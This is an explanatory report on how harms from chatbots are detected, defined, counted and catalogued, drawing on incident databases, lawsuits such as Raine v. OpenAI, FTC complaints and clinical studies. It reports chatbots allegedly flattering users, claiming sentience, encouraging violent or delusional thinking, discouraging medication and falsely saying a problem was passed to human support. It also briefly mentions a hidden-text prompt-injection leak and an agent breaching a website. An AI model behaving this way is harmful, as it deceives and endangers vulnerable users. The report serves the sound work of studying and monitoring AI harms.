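# AI incident reporting and emergency response: can the existing tools keep up with widely used chatbots?

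## What counts as an AI incident, and what would it mean to keep up?

AI incident reporting is the practice of noticing and recording cases where an artificial intelligence (AI) system has harmed someone, and passing them to people who can act on them. Other fields routinely report their own incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point to aviation, environmental monitoring and, closest to AI, computer security, where researchers, companies and governments share one catalogue of known software weaknesses. They found nothing comparable for AI. Perset and Aranda (2024) still called "AI incidents" an emerging term in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body.

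### The chatbot and the model behind it

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A chatbot is deployed once people use it for their own purposes, outside the developer's tests.

A chatbot and the model it runs on are separate things. One company, the developer, trains the model. It may offer the model in its own app, and it often rents out access so that other companies can send the model text and show the reply to their customers. A bank can use the model to run its help desk, a software firm can sell it to schools as a tutor, and a start-up can give it a name and a personality and market it as a companion. Each of these companies, called deployers, adds its own instructions, data and filters, and its customers may never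 learn whose model they are using. Some developers also publish a model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), and they cannot see how people use the downloaded copies.

A fault in one model can surface in many products at once without any one company seeing all of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the signs of an incident as scattered among partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that display a model's output. Product names can also mislead, because a brand can stay the same while the system under it changes. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) therefore warns researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. The guide sets the rules for the database,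 a public catalogue that editors compile from news stories, court filings and other open documents.

### Incidents, hazards, near misses and complaints

In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls how the database's founders chose the word "incident" for what they were collecting. "Accident" and "malfunction" left out intentional harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not describe events, and "crash" was too specific. "Incident" was broad enough to cover a chatbot that makes a mistake, one that a fraudster uses and one that an attacker breaks into.

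An AI incident, in the core sense, is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. One of the incidents studied in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is a November 2024 exchange in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, testers might find that a chatbot, late in a long conversation, starts to agree with a user who believes that the neighbours are poisoning the water. That tendency is a hazard even if, as far as anyone knows, it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

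In a near miss, a dangerous event happens but causes no harm. For example, a chatbot tells a parent the wrong dose of a child's medicine, and a pharmacist catches the error. For Atherton and McGregor to record a near harm, something outside the system usually has to prevent the harm. If the chatbot's own filter had blocked the answer, they would usually not record one, because the safeguard would have worked.

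A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. For example, a researcher might show that hidden text on a web page can make a chatbot reveal a user's earlier messages. Until an attacker tries the attack on a real target, the database's editors file the finding as an "issue", their word for a danger without a qualifying event.

Most chatbot failures are none of these. The service goes down for an afternoon, the chatbot refuses a harmless question, or it gets a date wrong and the user notices. These are ordinary complaints, no matter how many there are. An outage that draws thousands of reports is an incident only if it did consequential damage, for example by interrupting emergency care.

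Cases that fall between a complaint and an incident are hard to classify. Atherton and McGregor don't count a false or offensive answer as an incident by itself. They tell editors to look for reliance on the answer, psychological injury, disclosure of private information, unauthorised action or a credible path to harm. An invented legal citation is a product error if a lawyer deletes it from a draft, but an incident if it appears in a document filed with a court. The chatbot's output is identical in both cases, so a company that reads only its own logs may be unable to tell them apart.

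### Three general definitions

Three widely used definitions draw these lines in different places. The OECD's definition, as Perset and Aranda set it out, is that an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and use includes misuse. Both points matter for chatbots, which affect people mostly through what they tell them. The OECD classes events that could have caused harm but didn't, including near misses, as AI hazards. The wording took more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and officials, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, and leaves each jurisdiction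 free to choose which incidents and hazards to address.

The AI Incident Database covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether a system is "implicated", editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Paeth and colleagues concede that this question sometimes can't be answered. That will often be the case with chatbots, because a person in distress who talked to one for weeks usually had other troubles as well.

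The third definition comes from AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. The repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Its definition still reflects that focus. Sidhu and colleagues give the current wording, which defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". Read literally, this excludes anything a company settles in private. The event must also amount to a crisis, an emergency, a loss or a disruption, and it must have caused harm or been capable of causing it. An earlier wording, which *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reproduces, did not mention harm.

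The table applies the three definitions, read literally, to four invented cases.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user follows a chatbot's wrong dosage advice and falls ill | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |
| A pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Incident, once public |
| A researcher demonstrates a data leak that nobody has exploited | Hazard | Issue | No event, so no incident |
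| A survey links heavy chatbot use to worse mental health but identifies no individual cases | Incident if the chatbots led to the harm, otherwise perhaps a hazard | Issue | Doubtful, since nothing sudden happened |

The last row shows the second division, between an event and a pattern. The OECD included "series of events" in its definition partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. The AI Incident Database has moved the other way. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that it did index harms spread thinly across society, such as a video site's recommendations allegedly steering election-fraud content towards the viewers most inclined to doubt the result. Its October 2026 guide treats aggregate risk or a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident until someone can identify the underlying events. This makes the records cleaner, but it also makes it hard to count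 a slow harm across millions of conversations, which may be the most important kind a chatbot can do.

Statutes and official guidance use still narrower terms, among them "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53 and "control incident" in US federal guidance of October 2026. These differences are tolerable as long as nobody adds up totals based on different definitions. To combine the OECD's news-based monitor with the other two collections, Allmendinger and colleagues had to screen the monitor's entries for actual harm and merge duplicates. They counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

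### One answer, 10,000 users

People who agree on what an AI incident is could still disagree on how to count incidents. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers they have 90 days to dispute a fraudulent payment, when the true limit is 30. It gives this answer to 500 customers a day for 20 days, until a routine update happens to remove the error. All 10,000 customers believe it, wait too long and lose their money.

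This could be counted as a single incident because it involved one fault, one deployer and one bounded episode. Allmendinger and colleagues count this way, treating each harmful event or ongoing episode as one incident, together with any lawsuits and investigations that follow. But each customer suffered a separate loss on a separate date, so a register required to record every instance of harm would list 10,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database has an intermediate category, the "variant", for a distinct event with the same system, much the same cause and much the same harm as a known incident. Its editors avoid splitting a campaign into smaller records just to increase the count. If the same model gave the same wrong answer at four banks, counting four incidents would also be defensible. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeats of a failure are one incident or many, and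 how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments.

A count of episodes cannot distinguish a quick repair from a slow one. If the bank had corrected the answer after the first day, 500 customers would have lost money instead of 10,000, but the count would be 1 either way. In a count of people, one fault in a popular product can outweigh hundreds of unrelated faults elsewhere. The sensible record is one episode, with the number of people harmed and the number exposed. If only 600 of the 10,000 customers had acted on the answer, the record would show 600 harmed and 10,000 exposed. The bank could find the number exposed in its logs, but it would depend largely on customers coming forward to learn how many were harmed.

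The number of harmful answers also rises as more people use a chatbot, even if the model doesn't change. If one answer in a million is harmful, a chatbot that gives 50 million answers a day will produce about 50 harmful ones. If use doubles, it will produce about 100. Paeth and colleagues make the same point about applications with millions of users, where even a small chance of a fabricated answer can affect thousands of people.

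### From event to lesson

The steps from a harmful answer to a safer product are the event, its detection, a report, an investigation, a response and a lesson that others can use. The example of the bank's chatbot shows how each step can fail.

Responding to an incident starts with detecting it, which happens late in this case. Developers' automated filters check conversations for forbidden or dangerous content, and a wrong deadline looks like an ordinary helpful answer. The first customer learns of the mistake when the bank rejects a claim, more than 30 days after the first wrong answer, and by then all 10,000 customers have received it. People remain an important source of warnings even where monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

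Someone then has to report the problem. The customer may complain to the bank, the bank may or may not inform the model's developer, and either company may or may not inform an authority. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) argues that without laws and reporting standards, companies have little incentive to acknowledge such problems, because doing so exposes them to legal, financial and reputational damage. McGregor adds that the safety data engineers use to improve a product also bears on the company's liability for it.

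An investigation would have to establish whether the error came from the model, the bank's instructions or an outdated document the chatbot used. This would require conversation logs and a record of which version was running. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this information to be missing even under mandatory reporting, since logs can be incomplete or corrupted and systems change.

The response can include switching the feature off, correcting the answer, refunding customers, imposing a fine or changing how the bank reviews its chatbot. A company can withdraw a feature within the hour and investigate the cause afterwards, and it should do so if people are in danger.

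The last step, learning from reports, is the easiest to skip. According to the AI Incident Database's *About* page, its founders wanted a record of failures so that later developers could avoid repeating them. Sidhu and colleagues caution that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats learning from reports and sharing incident information as design questions in their own right.

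### Five tests of keeping up

Reporting arrangements keep up if this chain works at the scale and pace of chatbot use. Five tests make this possible to check.

1. Coverage. What share of the serious harm involving chatbots enters any record that someone outside the company can use? A short list proves little, because, as Atherton and McGregor caution, an absence of records is not evidence of an absence of incidents. Companies' own disclosures do not fill the gap at present: when Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with US securities filings, they found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% themselves.

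2. Speed. How long does it take to get from the event to its detection, from there to a report, and from the report to a remedy? The right comparison is with the spread of the fault. At 500 wrong answers a day, a correction at the end of the second day spares 9,000 of the bank's customers, and one after three weeks spares nobody.

3. Rates as well as counts. Is harm growing faster than use? McGregor puts the question on a "miles traveled" basis, with self-driving cars as the model case: they can spread to more roads and still become safer per mile. The equivalent for chatbots needs a measure of exposure, such as conversations or hours of use, broken down by type of product. Companies hold most of those figures.

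4. Power to act. Can whoever receives a report have the answer corrected, the feature restricted or the product withdrawn, including in other companies' products that use the same model? Few reports will call for anything drastic. The literature that *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reviews separates incidents from emergencies and crises, and a receiving body needs some way of telling early which one it has. For an open-weight model the question is harder, because no one can recall the copies.

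5. Lessons that reach other companies. After the first bank finds its error, do the other three that rent the same model check their own chatbots, and does a competing developer test for the same fault? A report that stays in one company's ticketing system, or in a regulator's confidential file, may still help the customers who were harmed. It passes this test only if somebody turns it into a warning specific enough for another company to act on.

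## How does harm involving a chatbot come to light?

The bank in the example learned of its wrong deadline from customers whose claims had failed. Real cases often come to light indirectly too, because nobody holds all the evidence. The company has the conversation but seldom learns what the user did next. Relatives, doctors and police officers may know that, but they rarely have the conversation.

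### Inside the company

A company that runs a chatbot can, in principle, check every message. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers do this in layers. Fast classifiers, models that score text for forbidden or dangerous content, screen each message and reply. Slower, more thorough classifiers then check the flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of pooled logs can find failures that the fast classifiers miss.

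The volume of messages makes it difficult for a chatbot company to detect harm. If people send a chatbot a billion messages a day and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages, it would produce about a million false alarms a day, far more than any staff could read. The company can raise the threshold for flagging a message and miss more real cases, or it can let software handle most of the flags.

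Classifiers also miss harms they were not designed to find. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. If that is true, a filter for self-harm or violence would have been no more likely to flag the schedule than to flag the bank's wrong deadline.

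Companies depend on human reports even for much simpler faults. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors for the AI services also gave more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Chen and colleagues point out that almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of software.

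These incidents were faults in a service, not harms to users. Half of them were performance problems, and only 14.5% involved invalid output from a model. The study therefore doesn't show that monitors catch 61.7% of harm. Monitors probably miss a larger share of harms than of faults, because a failing server shows up on a dashboard, but nothing changes on the company's side when a user stops taking a medicine.

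### Users and consumer agencies

Users know what happened after the conversation, but they may not connect it with the chatbot, and those who do may not find anyone to report it to. In March 2025 a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, about ChatGPT's effect on her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She wrote that the chatbot was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and that she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. A user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had said several times that it had passed a problem on to human support, when it had contacted nobody. The user reported spending hours at a screen waiting for help because of those assurances.

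Both complaints appear in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which draws on documents the news site obtained through a public records request. The FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, when the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users. Some were only about a subscription that was hard to cancel. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* is based on a wider request, which turned up about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. These low totals reflect how few people think of writing to the FTC more than how often chatbots cause harm.

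A consumer agency can compare complaints across companies and demand records that no user could get. Eight state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, went further and sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, with examples ranging from encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice to giving poor tax advice. The suits publicize many kinds of alleged harm at once, but OpenAI has yet to answer the accusations in court.

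### Families, courts and police

Relatives are often the first to notice that someone has changed, and after a death they may be the only people who can open the person's phone. If they sue, their complaint normally becomes public, and the court can order the company to produce its logs. On the day the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy group, and its co-counsel filed four more suits for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products. Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen earlier ones.

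To sue, a person or family needs evidence, stamina and a lawyer willing to take the case. A lawsuit also begins with one side's account. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant facts. The request is self-interested but reasonable, and it also applies to a company's own filings.

Police officers can seize a device and read the conversations on it, usually after a crime, unless someone, perhaps the chatbot's developer, has alerted them earlier. One woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Investigators' findings go into a police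 file, which the public may not see until a trial, if at all.

### Clinicians, journalists and researchers

A psychiatrist can recognise a delusion and follow a patient for months, but may never hear about the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in treatment for a first episode of psychosis. Six weeks of medication had brought limited improvement, and his parents had noticed growing secrecy, before it emerged that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI system. In some of the cases that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes, the patient's family mentioned the AI use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, reports that patients may also admit to using a chatbot but withhold what they told it. The clinician then lacks the evidence that would show whether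 the chatbot had reinforced the delusion.

Journalists and researchers can look for harm without waiting for a patient or a complaint. They can pose as vulnerable users and publish the chatbot's replies, which shows what the chatbot can do but not whether it has hurt anyone. They can also find victims and persuade them to share their conversations, but this depends on volunteers. Journalists especially also need a story that readers will want to follow, so they are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a pensioner's gradual withdrawal from friends.

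### Six filters

A harmful event must pass through six filters before it enters a public database. The table shows what has to happen at each one and applies invented pass rates to two invented groups, 100 sudden deaths and 10,000 slower harms such as dependence or a worsening delusion. Each cell gives the pass rate and the number of cases left.

| Filter | What has to happen | Sudden deaths (100) | Slow harms (10,000) |
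|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 100%, leaving 100 | 40%, leaving 4,000 |
| Attribution | Someone connects it with a chatbot | 50%, leaving 50 | 25%, leaving 1,000 |
| Recording | Someone writes the connection down | 80%, leaving 40 | 50%, leaving 500 |
| Disclosure | The record becomes public | 50%, leaving 20 | 2%, leaving 10 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find it | 90%, leaving 18 | 50%, leaving 5 |
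| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | 100%, leaving 18 | 40%, leaving 2 |

Each filter acts only on the cases that got through the one before, so the shares that get through multiply. For the slow harms, 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 comes to 0.0002, or two cases in 10,000. Even six filters that each let through 80% of cases would together let through only 26%.

The invented database ends up with 20 entries, of which 18 are deaths, so deaths make up 90% of the record even though they were 1% of the harm. More diligent editors could do little about this. Even if they found and accepted every public account, the database would hold 30 entries out of 10,100 cases. Improvements at an earlier stage can also mislead. If clinicians started asking every patient about chatbots, and the share of slow harms attributed to chatbots rose from 25% to 75%, the entries for slow harms would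 triple from two to six, even if the chatbots were no more harmful than before.

The share of chatbot harms that come to light is unknown, and it surely differs between countries and products. The direction of the bias in reporting is better established. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news reports tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones.

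### Raine v. OpenAI

One of the best-documented cases is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The details of what OpenAI's systems registered are allegations from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed for his parents. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for his death.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and was mentioning suicide to it by December. OpenAI's moderation software flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm content that month, and more than 20 a week by April. It flagged 377 messages in all, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, 16. The lawyers allege that despite this, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, and that the last photograph he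 sent, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

If the figures are right, a company that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 warnings, compared with 377 if it had acted on every flag. Software that judges messages one at a time may also miss a gradual decline. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analysed whole conversations, and that this would have revealed his growing isolation and his explicit plans. They also cite OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model he was using. It scored 100% on one category of self-harm requests with single prompts, but 73.5% in longer dialogues.

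According to the complaint, Adam's parents searched his devices after his death and found the conversations. Without that search, the lawyers write, OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever". The parents sued on 26 August 2025, 137 days after he died, and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times was the first to report it, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. That was about eight months after the first flags the complaint describes. On the day of the filing, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, quoted in the amended complaint, that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

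OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, arguing that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that they also said he had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. According to PC Gamer, the lawyers also pointed to terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Those terms may matter for liability, but they are of little use for judging whether the product was safe, since a person in crisis is unlikely to be thinking about them.

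The family's lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, while OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals to help in the same conversations. Both counts could be accurate, and a referral to a suicide hotline could well appear in both. Only the full transcripts could show what the chatbot was encouraging at each point. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

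The AI Incident Database has an entry for the case, to which its editors have attached OpenAI's statement as *Report 6892*. Of the six filters, detection and recording allegedly took place on OpenAI's servers while Adam was alive. Attribution and disclosure came later and depended on his parents, who had access to his devices and were willing to sue.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Dependence on a chatbot does not happen on a particular date, and neither, usually, does a delusion that deepens over several months. Research on such harms was slow to start. In October 2025, clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times said they knew of no systematic monitoring or research on the harms of chatbots. Researchers have since studied these harms through a close reading of a few people's conversations and a broad search of medical records.

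*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated from its own data how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but Moore and colleagues had to ask people for their logs. They collected logs through a survey and from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. Other participants came through journalists who had already investigated their stories.

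The team read samples of the logs, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a language model apply them to every message. To check the model's labels, they coded 560 messages by hand. Agreement between the model and the human coders was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Agreement among the human coders was 0.613 on a related measure. The model therefore agreed with the coders nearly as well as they agreed with each other, though neither figure is high.

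Moore and colleagues studied conversations from people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations also ran much longer after one side had expressed romantic interest, which is the closest the study comes to evidence on dependence, but Moore and colleagues caution that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use. Because of how the sample was chosen, the study can show what happens in a delusional spiral but not how common such spirals are.

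*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* reports a search of the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 people (Fortune, 2026) with mental illness in Denmark. Researchers searched the notes for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions, which affected 11.

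Thirty-eight in 54,000 is less than 0.1%, but that is not the rate of harm. Only about one patient in 430 had any note that mentioned a chatbot, while 24% of adults in a US survey cited by Moore and colleagues reported using chatbots for mental health. Danish patients may differ, and chatbots were still new for part of the period, but most use evidently never reached the notes. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase over time in entries that describe potential harm, though some of that increase may come from staff who have learned to ask about chatbots.

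Neither study can establish that a chatbot caused anyone's illness. People who are becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and an agreeable chatbot may then make them worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar provisional mechanism, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the model's sycophancy and false statements. In one published case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Many cases plausibly involve several such factors, which makes it hard even for a doctor who knows the patient well to determine the chatbot's role.

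In complaints to the FTC, users describe the harm themselves. A user in Virginia wrote that, over several weeks, ChatGPT produced detailed stories about murder investigations and assassination threats and, when asked, confirmed that they were real. The user reported going more than 24 hours without sleep for fear of being killed. Another complainant accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint". Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the agency had redacted them. People become less credible as witnesses the more a chatbot has distorted their beliefs, so an official might well dismiss the "soulprint" complaint as nonsense even though it could be a symptom of that harm.

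The evidence for dependence is thinner and comes largely from litigation. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight attorneys general allege OpenAI used flattery and a show of human emotion to build dependency, and several private suits make similar claims. A user who is content with the attachment has no reason to complain, and a doctor would have no obvious diagnosis to record.

Incident databases can undercount harm even when evidence of it has been published. The OECD's news-based monitor presents the Danish research as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), so anyone who counts entries will count the 38 patients as one. Several tests by journalists and researchers also share an entry, *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns*. The AI Incident Database would not count the 38 patients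 as incidents at all unless someone identified the individual cases, which medical confidentiality makes unlikely.

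## How much do the public incident databases catch?

Once a chatbot harm is public, somebody still has to find it and add it to a database. The best-known databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They contain an unknown but probably small share of chatbot harms, and their methods differ so much that comparing their totals makes little sense.

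### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors also search for cases. In the procedure that Atherton and McGregor set out, an editor first enters the document as a "report", with its full text, author and publication date. The editor then searches the existing entries for the same event, trying names, places and alternative spellings. If the event already has an entry, the editor adds the report to it, along with any later article, lawsuit or apology. If the event is new and within scope, the editor writes an entry with a cautious title, a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, a date, and tags for the developer, the deployer, the system and the people harmed.

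One incident can therefore have many reports. The database had collected 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, according to McGregor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 1,618 as the latest incident number at the end of July. The number of separate incidents is probably slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they merge two entries.

The OECD relies on software to find its entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that runs every day:

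1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles. If most of them describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its summary suggested.
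4. Another model writes a title, a summary and labels, such as the type of harm and the country, from three articles in different news outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

The OECD monitor had about 17,048 entries when its latest entry was dated 16 September 2026. By 10 November it had about 18,935, an increase of 34 a day. Editors added fewer than two entries a day to the AI Incident Database between May and July.

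People select the incidents in AIAAIC, as they do in the AI Incident Database. Allmendinger and colleagues found 2,872 incidents since 2016 in the two collections combined, after grouping records that described the same event. The AI Incident Database had only about 1,600, so AIAAIC must have contributed more than 1,000 that the other lacked. Their definitions differ, which explains part of the gap, but both groups read the same public record for much the same purpose, and each has evidently missed many incidents.

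MIT's tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so any incident missing from the database is also missing from the tracker. The tracker uses language models to read the database's reports and classify each incident by features such as its cause, its type of risk and the severity of the harm.

| Catalogue | How entries get in | What one entry stands for | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
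| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches | A specific event with harm or near harm | 1,618 incident numbers (end of July 2026) |
| OECD monitor | Software groups and classifies the news | A cluster of news about an incident or hazard | About 18,935 (10 November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | People select cases | A public incident or controversy | Over 1,000 that the AI Incident Database lacks (September 2026) |
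| MIT tracker | Language models classify existing entries | An incident in the AI Incident Database | No separate incidents |

### Why 19,000 and 1,600 are not rival counts

The OECD's total is almost twelve times that of the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards. *AIM*, the OECD monitor's public page, showed ten entries for 10 November 2026, four of them hazards. These were a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years, a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a proposed law, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components, and Western officials' worries about China's automated ports. Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors to leave out forecasts and general criticism, so probably none of the four would become an incident there.

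The two catalogues also differ in what they count as one event. The OECD's software adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event first appears, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This is a particular problem for chatbot cases, because the death, the lawsuit and the company's reply can be months apart. The comparison with similar entries should catch some but not all of these repeats. One entry for 10 November is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator. The model classified it as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. If the monitor already had an entry for the breach, it now counts the breach twice.

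Some labels are also doubtful. Another entry from that day covers 850 job cuts that Qantas had announced but not yet made, and is labelled as harm that has already happened.

Allmendinger and colleagues give some idea of how much these differences matter. They used language models to screen the OECD monitor's entries and merge duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that were not in the other two collections. The monitor displayed roughly 17,000 entries at about that time. Many of the other 11,000 or so were properly labelled hazards or overlapped with other collections, so not all of them were mistakes. Some duplicates probably remain among the 6,129, because the researchers told the model to keep two records separate when in doubt. They considered a leftover duplicate less harmful than a wrong merge, which would erase an incident.

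The page's subtitle, "Automated media discourse monitor", is a fair description. A rise in the total can mean more harm or more articles about AI, so *OECD's Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* measures its 14 themes by their share of coverage. But the monitor is fast, processing news that is one to four days old, and it has a wide reach. The ten entries for 10 November came from nine countries.

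### Entries that arrive a year late

The AI Incident Database is much slower. Of the 148 incidents its editors added between May and July 2026, Atherton groups 11 under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. Most of the 11 are based on allegations. The table lists them by incident date and shows how old each one was on 1 May.

| Entry | Incident date | Full months before 1 May 2026 |
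|---|---|---|
| Character.AI chatbots expose an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content | 1 June 2024 | 23 |
| Killing and assault in Maine by a man in a delusional state | 19 February 2025 | 14 |
| Attempted stabbing at a police station in Israel | 5 March 2025 | 13 |
| Suicide attempt by a Californian with delusions | 28 March 2025 | 13 |
| Florida State University shooting | 17 April 2025 | 12 |
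| Stalking and threats by a man in Pittsburgh | 1 May 2025 | 12 |
| School stabbing in Finland | 20 May 2025 | 11 |
| Suicide of a web developer in Montreal | 2 July 2025 | 9 |
| Florida pastor discouraged from seeking care before a lung clot | 13 July 2025 | 9 |
| Killing of two doctoral students in Florida | 16 April 2026 | 0 |
| Suicide of a teenager in Texas | 15 June 2026 | Within the period |

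Only the last of these incidents happened during the period of entry, and its title refers to an AI-generated video, not a chatbot. Nine of the 11 happened in July 2025 or earlier, and the median incident date is 1 May 2025, a year before the period began. The actual delays are longer than the table shows, since editors could have created an entry at any time up to the end of July 2026. The pastor's entry, for example, has a higher number than an entry about a fraud on 15 July 2026. If editors number entries in order, they added the pastor's case just over a year after it happened.

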